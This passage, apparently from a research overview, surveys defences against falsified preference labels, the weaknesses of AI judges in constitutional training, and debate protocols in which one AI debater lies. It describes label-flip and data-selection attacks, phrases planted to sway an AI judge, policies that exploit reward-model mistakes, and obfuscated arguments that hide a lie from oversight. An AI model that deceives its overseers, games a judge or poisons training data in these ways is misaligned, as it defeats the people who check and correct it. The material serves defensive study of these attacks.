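The developer seldom knows the flip rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% as a rule of thumb for real rating errors. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several rates and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. But held-out votes from the same raters will contain the same kinds of falsehood.

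Using a single flip rate for the whole dataset also makes the correction inaccurate when flips are unevenly spread across subjects. The table shows the correction applied to several subjects, including the one in the earlier example where an attacker flips 0.6% of all labels, all within that subject.

| What happened in the subject | True preference | Recorded | Rate assumed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
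| 20% random flips | 90% | 74% | 20% | 90% |
| No flips | 90% | 90% | 20% | 117% |
| No flips, and 30% sincerely disagree | 70% | 70% | 20% | 83% |
| 600 of 1,000 labels flipped | 90% | 42% | 0.6% | 42% |
| 600 of 1,000 labels flipped | 90% | 42% | 60% | 90% |

A corrected preference of 117% is impossible, and training towards it means the loss keeps falling however far the model moves towards the majority's answer. In the attacked subject, correcting with the overall false-label rate of 0.6% leaves the preference at 42%. Correcting with the local rate of 60% would recover the true 90% if the developer knew that rate, but the method requires a rate below 50%. Without outside evidence, a recorded preference of 42% could equally be what raters sincerely think.

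### Limiting the effect of implausible records

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't assume a flip rate. They give each record its own correction, δ, so that

P(recorded choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(lead of the recorded winner + δ)))

and they charge a penalty for every δ above zero. When a record strongly contradicts the other evidence, paying the penalty costs less than changing the scores to fit it. In effect, this limits how hard one record can pull on the scores. In ordinary training, the pull is the probability that the current scores give to the opposite outcome, which can come close to 1. With a penalty of 0.5, it can't exceed 0.5.

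Limiting each vote's influence on training helps against isolated false votes, but it can make the result worse when most votes on a subject are false, because the limit then applies to the honest votes. If many people vote on one pair of answers and 42% of the votes favor the better answer, ordinary training scores that answer 0.32 below the worse one. With a limit of 0.5, the gap grows to 0.57.

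Bukharin and colleagues proved that the reward model's error shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. A constant share of false labels, however small, doesn't meet this condition. Their proof sets the penalty so high that every δ stays at zero, which makes the method the same as ordinary training. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the corrections help, so evidence that they do has to come from experiments.

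In one experiment with three simulated robots, the researchers flipped the comparisons with the largest true differences. With about a quarter of the labels flipped, the robots achieved 8–21% of the performance they would have reached with the true reward, and the corrections raised this only to 16–26%. Results were better for language models trained on public data with no added flips, where the win rate against the starting model rose from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries.

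A simpler approach is to train once, discard the records that least fit the resulting model's predictions, and train again. *RIME* (2024) also filters labels by confidence. When Bukharin and colleagues tried a filter of this kind, the win rate rose to 62.6% on summaries but fell to 55.1% on dialogue, lower than with no filter.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow for a stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset and then changes any records they like, up to a share ε. The attacker can alter the answers as well as the votes. The method has three steps:

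1. Drop the share ε of records that fit the current scores worst, fit the scores again, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
2. Find the range of scores that the data leave plausible.
3. Choose a policy that does well even under unfavourable scores in that range.

The guarantee depends on coverage, or how well the comparisons reveal the value of every feature that matters. With the best coverage, the harm is roughly proportional to ε. Under two weaker coverage conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. For ε = 1%, the three terms are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, each multiplied by constants that grow with the number of features. The theory assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, and the researchers leave tests on language models to future work.

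Coverage matters in the example of the attacked subject. Suppose the dataset also has 99 honest subjects of the same size, each with 90% of votes for the better answer, and the scores for one subject don't affect those for another. The method can drop 600 records. It gets the best fit by dropping all 100 votes for the worse answer in each of six honest subjects, because these votes look least plausible. Neither side's votes in the attacked subject look implausible enough to drop, so the method discards 600 honest votes and keeps every false one.

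This is consistent with the theorem, whose bound on harm grows with the ratio of corruption to coverage. False labels on 0.6% of the data are a lot for a subject that makes up only 1% of it.

### Modelling what raters know and how reliable they are

Some false labels come from sincere raters who can't tell which answer is right. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes adjusting the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater's choices are likely to match their real preferences. In a test where raters were likely to make mistakes, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods did.

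A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose raters can't look anything up, and only 60% choose the factually correct answer. The ordinary model scores that answer 0.41 higher than the other. If the developer multiplies the score difference by 0.2 on questions that raters find this hard, the same votes imply a lead of 2.03, because even a slight preference from such raters suggests a large difference in quality. But if a small group of liars tipped the vote to 60%, their preferred answer would get the same larger lead.

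Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use the Dawid-Skene model to estimate raters' reliability from their votes, and they drop pairs that the model classifies as ties. The remaining pairs get more weight in DPO when reliable raters agree. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair with a 3–2 vote gets 0.51.

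The method was tested on two datasets with several ratings per pair. On MultiPref, which has 227 raters, it raised the win rate of a DPO-trained Llama-3 8B on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate on the same test fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. Filtering the pairs only by the raters' stated confidence raised Llama's win rate to 45.2%, about half of the full method's gain, without estimating anyone's reliability.

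The method needs to know who cast each vote. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't record this, so Huang and colleagues grouped votes by their position in the list for each pair. The results still mostly improved, but a position may combine several people's votes, and a saboteur among them would be hard to find. Even on MultiPref, most raters with very low scores had rated too few pairs for a stable estimate.

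### Filtering with reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust the records on which they disagree. Coste and colleagues used such ensembles in 2023 to stop policies from exploiting the mistakes of a single reward model. Ensembles are less useful when the false labels are consistent. If developers train ten models, each on a random tenth of the 100,000 comparisons, each model's share includes about 100 from the attacked subject, and each model has about a 94% chance of ranking the worse answer first. Their agreement would make the false labels look trustworthy.

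Another approach is to examine the reward model's internals. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They looked for features whose activity differed greatly between chosen and rejected answers, and GPT-4o rated each one's relevance to safety. They used the 32 remaining features to score how much safer the chosen answer in each pair appeared than the rejected one.

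Removing the lowest-scoring pairs improved the reward model's results on safety tests. Flipping the labels on the highest-scoring pairs made those results much worse but had little effect on ordinary chat. The score therefore helps developers find bad labels and attackers choose which labels to flip.

The method also finds its features in the dataset it is meant to check. If an attacker flipped most of the labels on one kind of harmful request, features linked to complying with those requests could be associated with the chosen responses. The filter might then remove the honestly labeled pairs. A developer could reduce this risk by using a separate dataset from a trusted source to choose the features.

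### When sincere dissent looks like an attack

All these methods treat some disagreement as error, so they can also remove sincere minority opinions. Bukharin and colleagues list personal bias as a cause of incorrect labels, and Huang and colleagues assume that each pair has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this assumption as a statistical device for combining votes, not a claim that every question has a right answer, but training still uses only the inferred preference.

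Suppose 30% of raters sincerely prefer blunt comments on their writing and the other 70% prefer diplomatic ones. Robust DPO with an assumed flip rate of 20% reduces the minority's apparent share from 30% to 17%, and the method of Bukharin and colleagues, with a penalty of 0.5, reduces it to 21%.

The Dawid-Skene model can even count dissenting votes for the other side. Suppose most raters prefer diplomatic comments and the rest prefer blunt ones. Each rater picks the kind they prefer 90% of the time and judges nothing else. The model treats the majority's preference as the truth and reverses the minority's votes, as it would a saboteur's. A sincere vote for bluntness then counts as evidence that diplomacy is better.

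Huang and colleagues' method treated 29% of pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2 as ties, up from 12% in each with simple voting. It filtered all of these pairs out of the training data. Some were probably just unclear, but people may have had good reasons to disagree on others. A model that learns nothing from these pairs will tend to keep its existing habits, which may suit neither side of the disagreement.

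Removing the minority's votes usually does little harm on a question of fact, such as a drug's side effects. But Coyne's warning against agreement checks on representative panels also applies to these filters when the question is about tone or politics. Keeping each group's votes separate would at least let an auditor see whose opinions a filter removes.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows which records a defence will remove can falsify others instead. Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method with random flips, and the robot experiments flipped preferences by fixed rules, so neither set of tests shows what such an attacker could do.

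*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* tests a defence against an attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip. In the simplified policies it covers, flipping a label has more effect when the two answers differ more in their features, and this difference doesn't depend on which answer is labelled the winner. The developer can therefore calculate each pair's potential effect before training, without identifying the false labels, and drop the K pairs with the largest effects, where K is the most labels the attacker could have flipped. Another version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

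The experiments used 160,000 comparisons and flipped 30% of the labels, which the paper calls a severe stress test. The outcome measure was the distance between the resulting policy and one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped exactly the pairs with the largest effect, dropping those pairs reduced this distance by 88%, from 0.155 to 0.018. In the second attack, the attacker chose flips that would steer the model towards a particular policy. The developer also used a penalty here that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and dropping pairs reduced the distance by only 9% compared with the penalty alone. When the attacker flipped fewer labels, the loss of good data could outweigh the protection.

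Yang and colleagues designed the steering attack against ordinary DPO in their earlier paper. An attacker who knew about the new defence could leave the 48,000 dropped pairs alone and flip 48,000 of the remaining 112,000, or 43% of the data used in training. The defence's theorem covers this attacker because it holds for any choice of up to K flips, but it only limits the damage. If all pairs have a similar effect, this limit is higher than the damage the same flips could do without the defence, because they would then be only 30% of the training data.

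Mandal and colleagues' guarantee also covers an attacker who knows the method, as long as its assumptions hold. To test other defences, a developer would have to search for the most damaging attack. Yang and colleagues show that even deciding whether any set of flipped preference labels can produce a given policy is NP-hard in general, so failing to find an attack is weak evidence of safety. They also show how to certify that no attack with up to K flips can succeed, but the calculation requires the clean dataset, which a developer who suspects an attack doesn't have.

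### What the guarantees assume

The table lists what the developer has to know or trust for each method to work as intended.

| Method | Limit on false data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | A known flip rate below 50%, the same for every record | Comparisons that cover the relevant features |
| Corrections for single records | Few false labels, none of them extreme | Enough comparisons for each score |
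| Dropping the worst-fitting records | A known maximum share | Coverage, and rewards that depend on known features |
| Dropping pairs with the largest potential effect | A known maximum number of flips | A simplified policy that stays near its starting point |
| Weighting by reliability | A crowd that is mostly right | Raters' identities, several ratings per pair, one true preference |
| Filtering by internal features | Too few false labels to change which features look safe | A trustworthy reward model and feature ratings |

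Training on preference data requires some assumption about participants' honesty, because honest and manipulated voting can produce the same votes. If 42% of votes favor an answer, an attacker may have reversed most of the votes on that subject, or most people may sincerely prefer the other answer. More elaborate statistics can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone.

A developer can get outside evidence by asking trusted experts to judge some of the pairs again. Repeating the earlier 50-pair check in all 100 subjects would take 5,000 judgments, or 5% of the dataset. But an attacker can choose a narrower subject. If it has only 100 comparisons, flipping 60 of them produces the same 42%. Checking 50 pairs in each of 1,000 subjects that size would mean judging half the dataset again.

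## Replacing human raters with an AI model and a constitution

An AI model can judge a hundred thousand comparisons for much less than experts would charge to judge five thousand. In Constitutional AI, a model judges harmlessness while people still judge helpfulness. To recognise harm, the developer then depends on the people who wrote the principles, the model that applies them, that model's training data, and the text it reads, rather than on honest raters.

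### The procedure step by step

Bai and colleagues started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and with 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these, and a language model generated the rest.

In the first step, critique, the helpful model answers a prompt, receives one of 16 principles drawn at random, and describes what is wrong with its answer. In one example, someone asks how to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model then writes in its critique that getting into the wifi is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. The step assumes that the people who drafted the principles wrote down what the developer wants, and that the crowdworkers whose votes trained the helpful model were sincere.

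The model then revises its answer to fix the problems it has listed. It repeats critique and revision four times for each prompt, with a new random principle each time, and a pretrained model learns to imitate the results. Revision relies on the same people as the critique. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did about as well without the critique, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a critique explains the revision that follows it.

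In the comparison step, the newly trained model writes two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model reads the conversation, both answers and a randomly chosen principle, such as one asking which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would give. The label is the pair of probabilities it assigns to the two answers, such as 70% and 30%. In the main version, the feedback model had only been pretrained, so its picture of a wise and ethical person came from its pretraining text and a few worked examples. The step assumes that nobody had poisoned that text and that nothing in the prompt or the answers was written to sway the feedback model.

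The last step is reinforcement learning. The developers fitted a reward model to the AI's labels and the crowdworkers' votes on helpfulness, then trained the policy against it using nearly a million additional machine-written prompts. Nobody judged individual answers at this stage, so the reward model's mistakes went uncorrected. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh, or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the provocative prompts.

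### Anthropic's current constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons behind them and keeps fixed rules for some high-stakes behaviour. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models to comment on it. Claude models use the constitution to write training conversations and answers and to rank possible answers, and Anthropic can train later models on the results. An earlier model can therefore influence a later one through the constitution, the examples and the rankings.

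Publishing the constitution lets outsiders compare Claude's behaviour with what Anthropic intended. But Anthropic used the text before making it public. In *Claude's new constitution*, Willison (2026) reports that a user got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce much of it in late 2025, and that Anthropic then confirmed it was part of the training. The full document contains more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

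Even a document of that length leaves many decisions to the model that applies it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares such models to judges. When statutes and precedents allow several outcomes, a judge has to choose based on values, and Caputo asks whose values these should be. In AI feedback, they are largely the feedback model's, so two developers who use the same constitution with different feedback models could get different labels. An auditor therefore needs to see a sample of the labels as well as the constitution.

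### Consistent judgments and shared mistakes

Using an AI judge avoids the problems of human raters getting tired, renting out their accounts or clicking at random to save time. AI models are also fairly good at recognising harm. On 221 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written earlier, models picked the better answer well over 90% of the time, so Bai and colleagues wrote 217 harder ones. Crowdworkers found the assistants trained on AI feedback less harmful than equally helpful ones trained on human feedback alone. Correcting the rules is also quick. When the policy became too harsh, the researchers reworded some principles instead of collecting new votes, and this seemed to help.

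This consistency also concentrates influence over the labels. Each of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors supplied perhaps a fortieth of the comparisons. The AI feedback model used each of its 16 principles to produce about 11,400 labels, and anyone who could alter the model could affect all 182,831.

It also makes a second opinion worth less. If three independent raters each err on 10% of pairs, at least two of them err on the same pair with probability

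3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Three copies of one model that share all their errors are wrong 10% of the time, the same as one copy. Their agreement is misleading too. When three independent raters all agree, they are wrong about once in 730 cases, but the three copies always agree and are wrong once in ten.

Real judges probably fall between these extremes. In the table below, each judge errs on 10% of pairs. All the judges share some of these errors and make the rest independently.

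| Pairs on which all judges err together | Majority of 3 is wrong | Majority of 9 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding AI judges, like adding human raters, doesn't remove the errors they share. Dung and Mai note that AI feedback works even when the judge and the model in training were fine-tuned from the same starting point. That is convenient for developers, but such a judge is likely to miss the trained model's mistakes.

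### Irrelevant features and planted text

A judge's errors matter most when they follow a pattern that training can exploit. Research on AI judges has found that the order, length and formatting of the answers and the wording of the instructions can affect the verdict. Even trivial features can affect a model's choices. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) describes experiments in which models chose between pairs of names or numbers, with up to 50 wordings of the question and each pair shown in both orders. Many features of the items appeared among the winners significantly more or less often than expected by chance.

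A developer can cancel an AI rater's preference for the first answer by asking it to compare the answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. This doesn't remove a preference for long answers or a bias written into the instructions, as in the rubrics that reward agreement.

Someone can also try to influence the judge by adding a sentence to a prompt or an answer, such as a claim that an expert has already approved the answer or an instruction to give full marks. A language model receives its instructions and the material to be graded as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence it should only have evaluated. In constitutional training, a crowdworker who wrote prompts could have tried this without rating any answers.

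The policy can also produce such a sentence by chance, without an attacker. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that raises the judge's score for no good reason, and the optimisation strength β is 5. Training raises the phrase's frequency from 0.1% to 13% if it adds 1 to the score, and to 96% if it adds 2.

Bai and colleagues used a technique that limits the damage when the feedback model reasons in writing before deciding. Its labels then came out close to 0% or 100%, and training worked better when the researchers confined them to between 40% and 60%. A label of 99% implies a score lead of 4.6, while a label of 60% implies a lead of only 0.41. But if the feedback model makes the same mistake every time, even a lead of 0.41 at β = 5 raises the probability of the worse of two equally likely answers from 50% to 88%.

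### Judges that favour their own family

Several studies report that AI judges prefer their own answers, or answers that resemble their training data. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) lists this bias among the known weaknesses of AI judges. Its effect on training depends on where the answers come from. Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the score of any answer from its own family of models. That answer would then beat an equally good answer from another family 62% of the time. A public dataset that mixes answers from many models would record this bias as a difference in quality.

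In constitutional training, both answers come from the same model, so any fixed bonus the judge gives that model's answers would cancel out. The judge would still prefer whichever answer is more typical of its own writing. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, studied an extreme case in which the judge's score was the probability it gave to the text. When judge and student were the same model, the scores correlated almost perfectly (0.98 to 1.00) with the probabilities the student already gave to its own answers. Training then pushed the student towards its most typical output. A judge that reads a principle and picks a winner should show this tendency less strongly, but an auditor can test for it by checking whether the winning answers are also the ones the judge would be most likely to write.

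### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can also pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model sometimes named the same animal as its favourite.

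Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning fragile in small open models. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving a model's parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. With the right size of addition, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. The share was only 12.9% when the researchers tested the model without the standing instructions used in training, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

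However, data can still carry a trait that fails to transfer. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the hidden instruction even from number lists that had barely affected the student. Small changes to the training, such as adding random words to the student's instructions, then made the trait appear.

In these experiments the student copied a teacher's text. A judge supplies only verdicts, which carry far less information, but Magistrali and colleagues found that verdicts can be enough to pass on a trait. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a judge prompted to love an animal chose one list to prefer and one to reject. After DPO, the student's preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than a control model's. When the researchers swapped the labels, it was 7.9 points lower, so the labels must have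 carried the trait. The effect was weakest for pandas. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened it.

The design made the effect more likely to appear, because the researchers chose each pair by comparing the judge's scores with and without the animal prompt, which removes almost everything else the judge responds to. Kim and Choi tested the more realistic case, in which the student learns from the judge's full score. Their students had 1 to 2 billion parameters and wrote numbers or invented words. In 17 of 46 usable settings, the student's preference shifted detectably towards the judge's favourite animal. In two of these settings, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between two judges, and the shift disappeared.

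The shifts were tiny. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%, and the animals that students named when asked hardly changed. With judges that liked rude or harsh answers, some students became at most one percentage point more likely to describe themselves that way. In a few settings, the student moved away from the judge's preference. The results show that the channel exists, but the effects are far too small to explain a visible change in a commercial assistant.

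The trait may last, though. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that animal preferences faded slowly over ten generations of models trained on number lists. This matters to any company whose models produce training data for their successors.

Cleaning the data may only move the problem. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) describes an attempt to block a trait by fixing the number values that carried it. The paper reports that the teacher still influenced the student, although in the one well-established case it pushed the student towards the other animal in the test.

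### Principles chosen by the public

If a few authors can bias thousands of labels, a developer might respond by letting more people write the principles. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals online, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution.

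An organised group could change the result of such a vote. Suppose a principle needs a majority and 46% of sincere voters support it. If anyone can join and 1,000 sincere participants vote, the group can pass the principle with 81 extra accounts. Participants seldom vote on every proposal, and if only 100 sincere participants vote on one, the group needs just nine accounts. Inviting a random sample of the public makes this much harder, because the group can't choose who is invited.

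Another safeguard is to require support from every group of participants. Some consultation software groups participants by how they vote, and ranks proposed principles by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A principle that 80% of each of two groups accept scores 0.64, and one that only one group supports scores much lower. But this rule also lets an organised group veto a principle. If 50 people vote so similarly that the software treats them as a third group, and only 5% of them accept the principle, its score falls to 0.03.

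A biased principle is easier to find than a biased set of votes, since anyone can read it. But the developer still decides how to merge and reword the proposals, and which model interprets the resulting principles.

### Judges from unrelated families

Using judges from different developers should reduce shared errors, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. An auditor can measure this by testing them on questions with known answers. If two judges each err on 10% of the questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If instead both are wrong on 6%, they share most of their mistakes, and the second judge adds little. AI feedback can also come from having models debate before a judge decides, but this depends on the judge not being misled.

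The evidence on hidden traits seems to support using unrelated judges. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any setting when the judge came from a different model family from the student's or was a larger model from either family. These judges had the same preference but rewarded different strings, so their scores didn't push the student in a consistent direction. However, all the judges favoured the letters of the animal's name in invented words.

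Ordinary text contains many more cues that unrelated models share. Hu and colleagues instructed a 1-billion-parameter model to be extremely sycophantic, then searched 740,000 real preference pairs for those where the instruction made the winning answer more likely relative to the losing one. They kept the 25,000 best matches and changed no labels. DPO on this selection made five models more sycophantic than DPO on a random selection did, and four of the five were unrelated to the model used to choose the pairs. The method also worked with an instruction to be malicious. A judge from another model family is therefore a weak defence when someone can choose which pairs to keep.

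The researchers also developed a way to detect such a selection. It searches for a written instruction that, if given to a model, would best explain the dataset's preferences. For almost all the student models, at least one of three searches produced a text that pointed to the hidden trait, while searches on random data almost never did. The recovered texts can include invented details, such as strong opinions about carbs, and the researchers tested the method only on datasets built to contain such a trait.

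### Adding trusted human judgments

Asking people to judge a random sample of the AI's verdicts reveals errors that all the AI judges share. The people must judge without a chatbot's help. With 500 verdicts and a true error rate of 10%, chance typically moves the estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. This takes little human work, since 500 is less than 0.3% of the labels in Anthropic's experiment. But if a planted phrase appears in one answer in 1,000, a sample of 500 verdicts, which covers 1,000 answers, misses it completely 37% of the time. Sampling also can't reveal a subliminal trait, because each verdict looks reasonable on its own.

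Developers can also use trusted human labels to correct the AI's labels, but simply adding them to the dataset achieves very little. Suppose an AI judge chooses the more flattering answer in 60% of 100,000 pairs, and trusted people would choose it in 45%. Adding 1,000 human labels lowers the combined figure only to 59.9%. It is better to have people judge 1,000 random pairs that the AI has also judged, and calculate

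corrected rate = AI's rate on all pairs + (people's rate − AI's rate) on the shared pairs

If the AI again chooses flattery in 60% of the shared pairs and people in 45%, the corrected rate is 45%.

The more often the AI labels match the human ones, the more precision they add. If people and the AI disagree on 20% of pairs, the corrected rate is about as precise as one based on 1,400 human labels. If they disagree on only 5%, with no overall lean in either direction, it is as precise as one based on 4,700. The formula corrects an average, so a developer who suspects a bias on one subject needs a separate sample of human labels on that subject.

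This correction wasn't possible with Anthropic's 2022 dataset, despite its many human labels, because people had judged only helpfulness and the AI had judged only harmlessness. Bai and colleagues point out that a developer could collect human and AI labels for both qualities.

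## Using debate when a debater may lie

AI feedback works only if the judging model applies its principles faithfully. Debate is instead designed for debaters who will lie whenever it helps them win, and it aims to prevent lies from winning. It still requires a sincere judge and, for every liar, an opponent able and willing to expose the lie.

### The rules of the game

In the game designed by Irving and colleagues, two AI models, here called Alice and Bob, take turns arguing before a judge. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Nobody assigns sides, so both can give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood.

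Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left that would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of argument and never list all the advantages of each place. A debater who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses.

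Holding debaters to their answers makes lying harder. In a toy experiment with pictures of handwritten digits, the honest debater won 88.9% of games when the liar had to commit to one false answer in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could change it.

Irving and colleagues hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. If so, a debater's best opening move is a true answer, because the opponent would expose a false one.

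### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues support this hope with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can answer only questions it can solve within that time. It can settle harder questions if an AI model gives it a solution to check, and still harder ones if an opponent attacks that solution. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

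Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says there are 170. She must then say how many are below 500 and how many are above, and her two numbers must add up to 170. The true numbers are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a half she has miscounted, Alice splits that half in two, and after about ten rounds they are arguing over whether a single number is prime. The judge has only done some addition and tested one number. Bob could not have won if Alice had said 168.

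The theorem assumes a judge who never makes a mistake and two debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Bob needs that power because he can't tell which half Alice miscounted without counting the primes himself. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on trials of debate with human debaters and judges. They had found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. In one, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. Their remedy for AI debaters is cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

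"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" describes arguments that contain a fatal error neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. It reports no remedy for them.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with a 1,000-step argument that works only if every step is true, and exactly one is false. Bob can say only that each step has a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Checking 100 steps raises the chance to 10%, and reaching 95% requires checking 950.

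The judge can't take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because a lying Bob could say the same about 1,000 true steps. Suppose the judge initially thinks that a flawed argument and a sound one are equally likely. Checking one step and finding nothing wrong lowers the probability of a flaw from 50% to 49.97%. After 100 such checks, the probability is still 47%.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a very large number that is not prime, to illustrate the problem. An honest debater can prove that it is not prime with a test that doesn't reveal its factors. A liar picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, which is so hard that encryption relies on its difficulty. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular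 trick would fool a judge, who could learn that the honest proof is much easier to check. But they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they studied.

The liar doesn't need to know where the error is. They can repeatedly choose and argue for a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything.

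Refuting a lie can be harder than telling one when debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only if an argument is short enough for the debaters to find a single error, or robust enough that it would take many errors to overturn it.

### Writing out the whole argument

In the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the debaters work with an argument short enough to search completely. In the simplest version, Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he disputes, and the judge examines only that step. An honest debater can win with little more computing than the task requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. Alice can no longer hide one false step among 1,000, because Bob can read them all.

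Another version allows human raters to disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning. She leaves out one study and predicts that 75% of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. The debater who is right about the overall question wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable.

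The number of judgments may not grow with the argument, but it can still be very large. It grows with the square of K, which limits how much small errors in judging single steps can change the final answer. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million judgments, because the protocol measures the raters' opinion to within a fraction of a percentage point. A practical version would have to measure it much less precisely.

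The guarantee assumes that people could check the argument step by step, that debaters can predict how people would judge any step, and that cross-examined copies can't communicate. It also assumes that Alice can write the argument out in full, which is often unrealistic. For a large software change, she would have to document how and why every part works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's own reasoning can be short even when the version that people can check is far too long to produce. When the full argument is too long to write, the debaters have to divide the problem into parts as they go, and a liar can again divide it so that nobody can find the error.

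### Giving each step a probability

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the false step. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she can't find a mistake in Bob's numbers, he wins.

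Bob can give every step of the 1,000-step argument a probability of 99.9%. Alice doesn't know which step is false either, so she can't show that any of these numbers is wrong. Yet the whole argument can be false, since each step can be 99.9% likely to be true even when it is certain that one of them is false.

On average, an honest Bob beats a lying Alice with about as much computing power as she uses, even if her argument is obfuscated. An honest Alice can always win if she finds a stable way to divide her claim into subclaims that she can solve. The division is stable if small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

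An honest argument of 1,000 necessary steps is not stable, because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99.9% can overturn it. The protocol therefore rejects it along with the dishonest one. To win, Alice has to find an argument that still holds when its parts are in some doubt. For example, if she has written a program, she can supply enough tests to make a strong case together, even if Bob doubts each one.

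Arguments can also look more stable than they are. One way to make an argument stable is to take a majority vote among several pieces of evidence for each subclaim. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate protocols, points out that this assumes the pieces are independent, which the protocol can't check. Ten studies that reuse one faulty dataset would count as ten pieces of evidence.

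The guarantee against a lying Alice holds only on average over many questions, so she may get away with lying on some of them. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, because he constructs it by repeatedly playing her against herself, which he can do only once her strategy is fixed. Three later co-authors found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability.

### Choosing a subclaim at random

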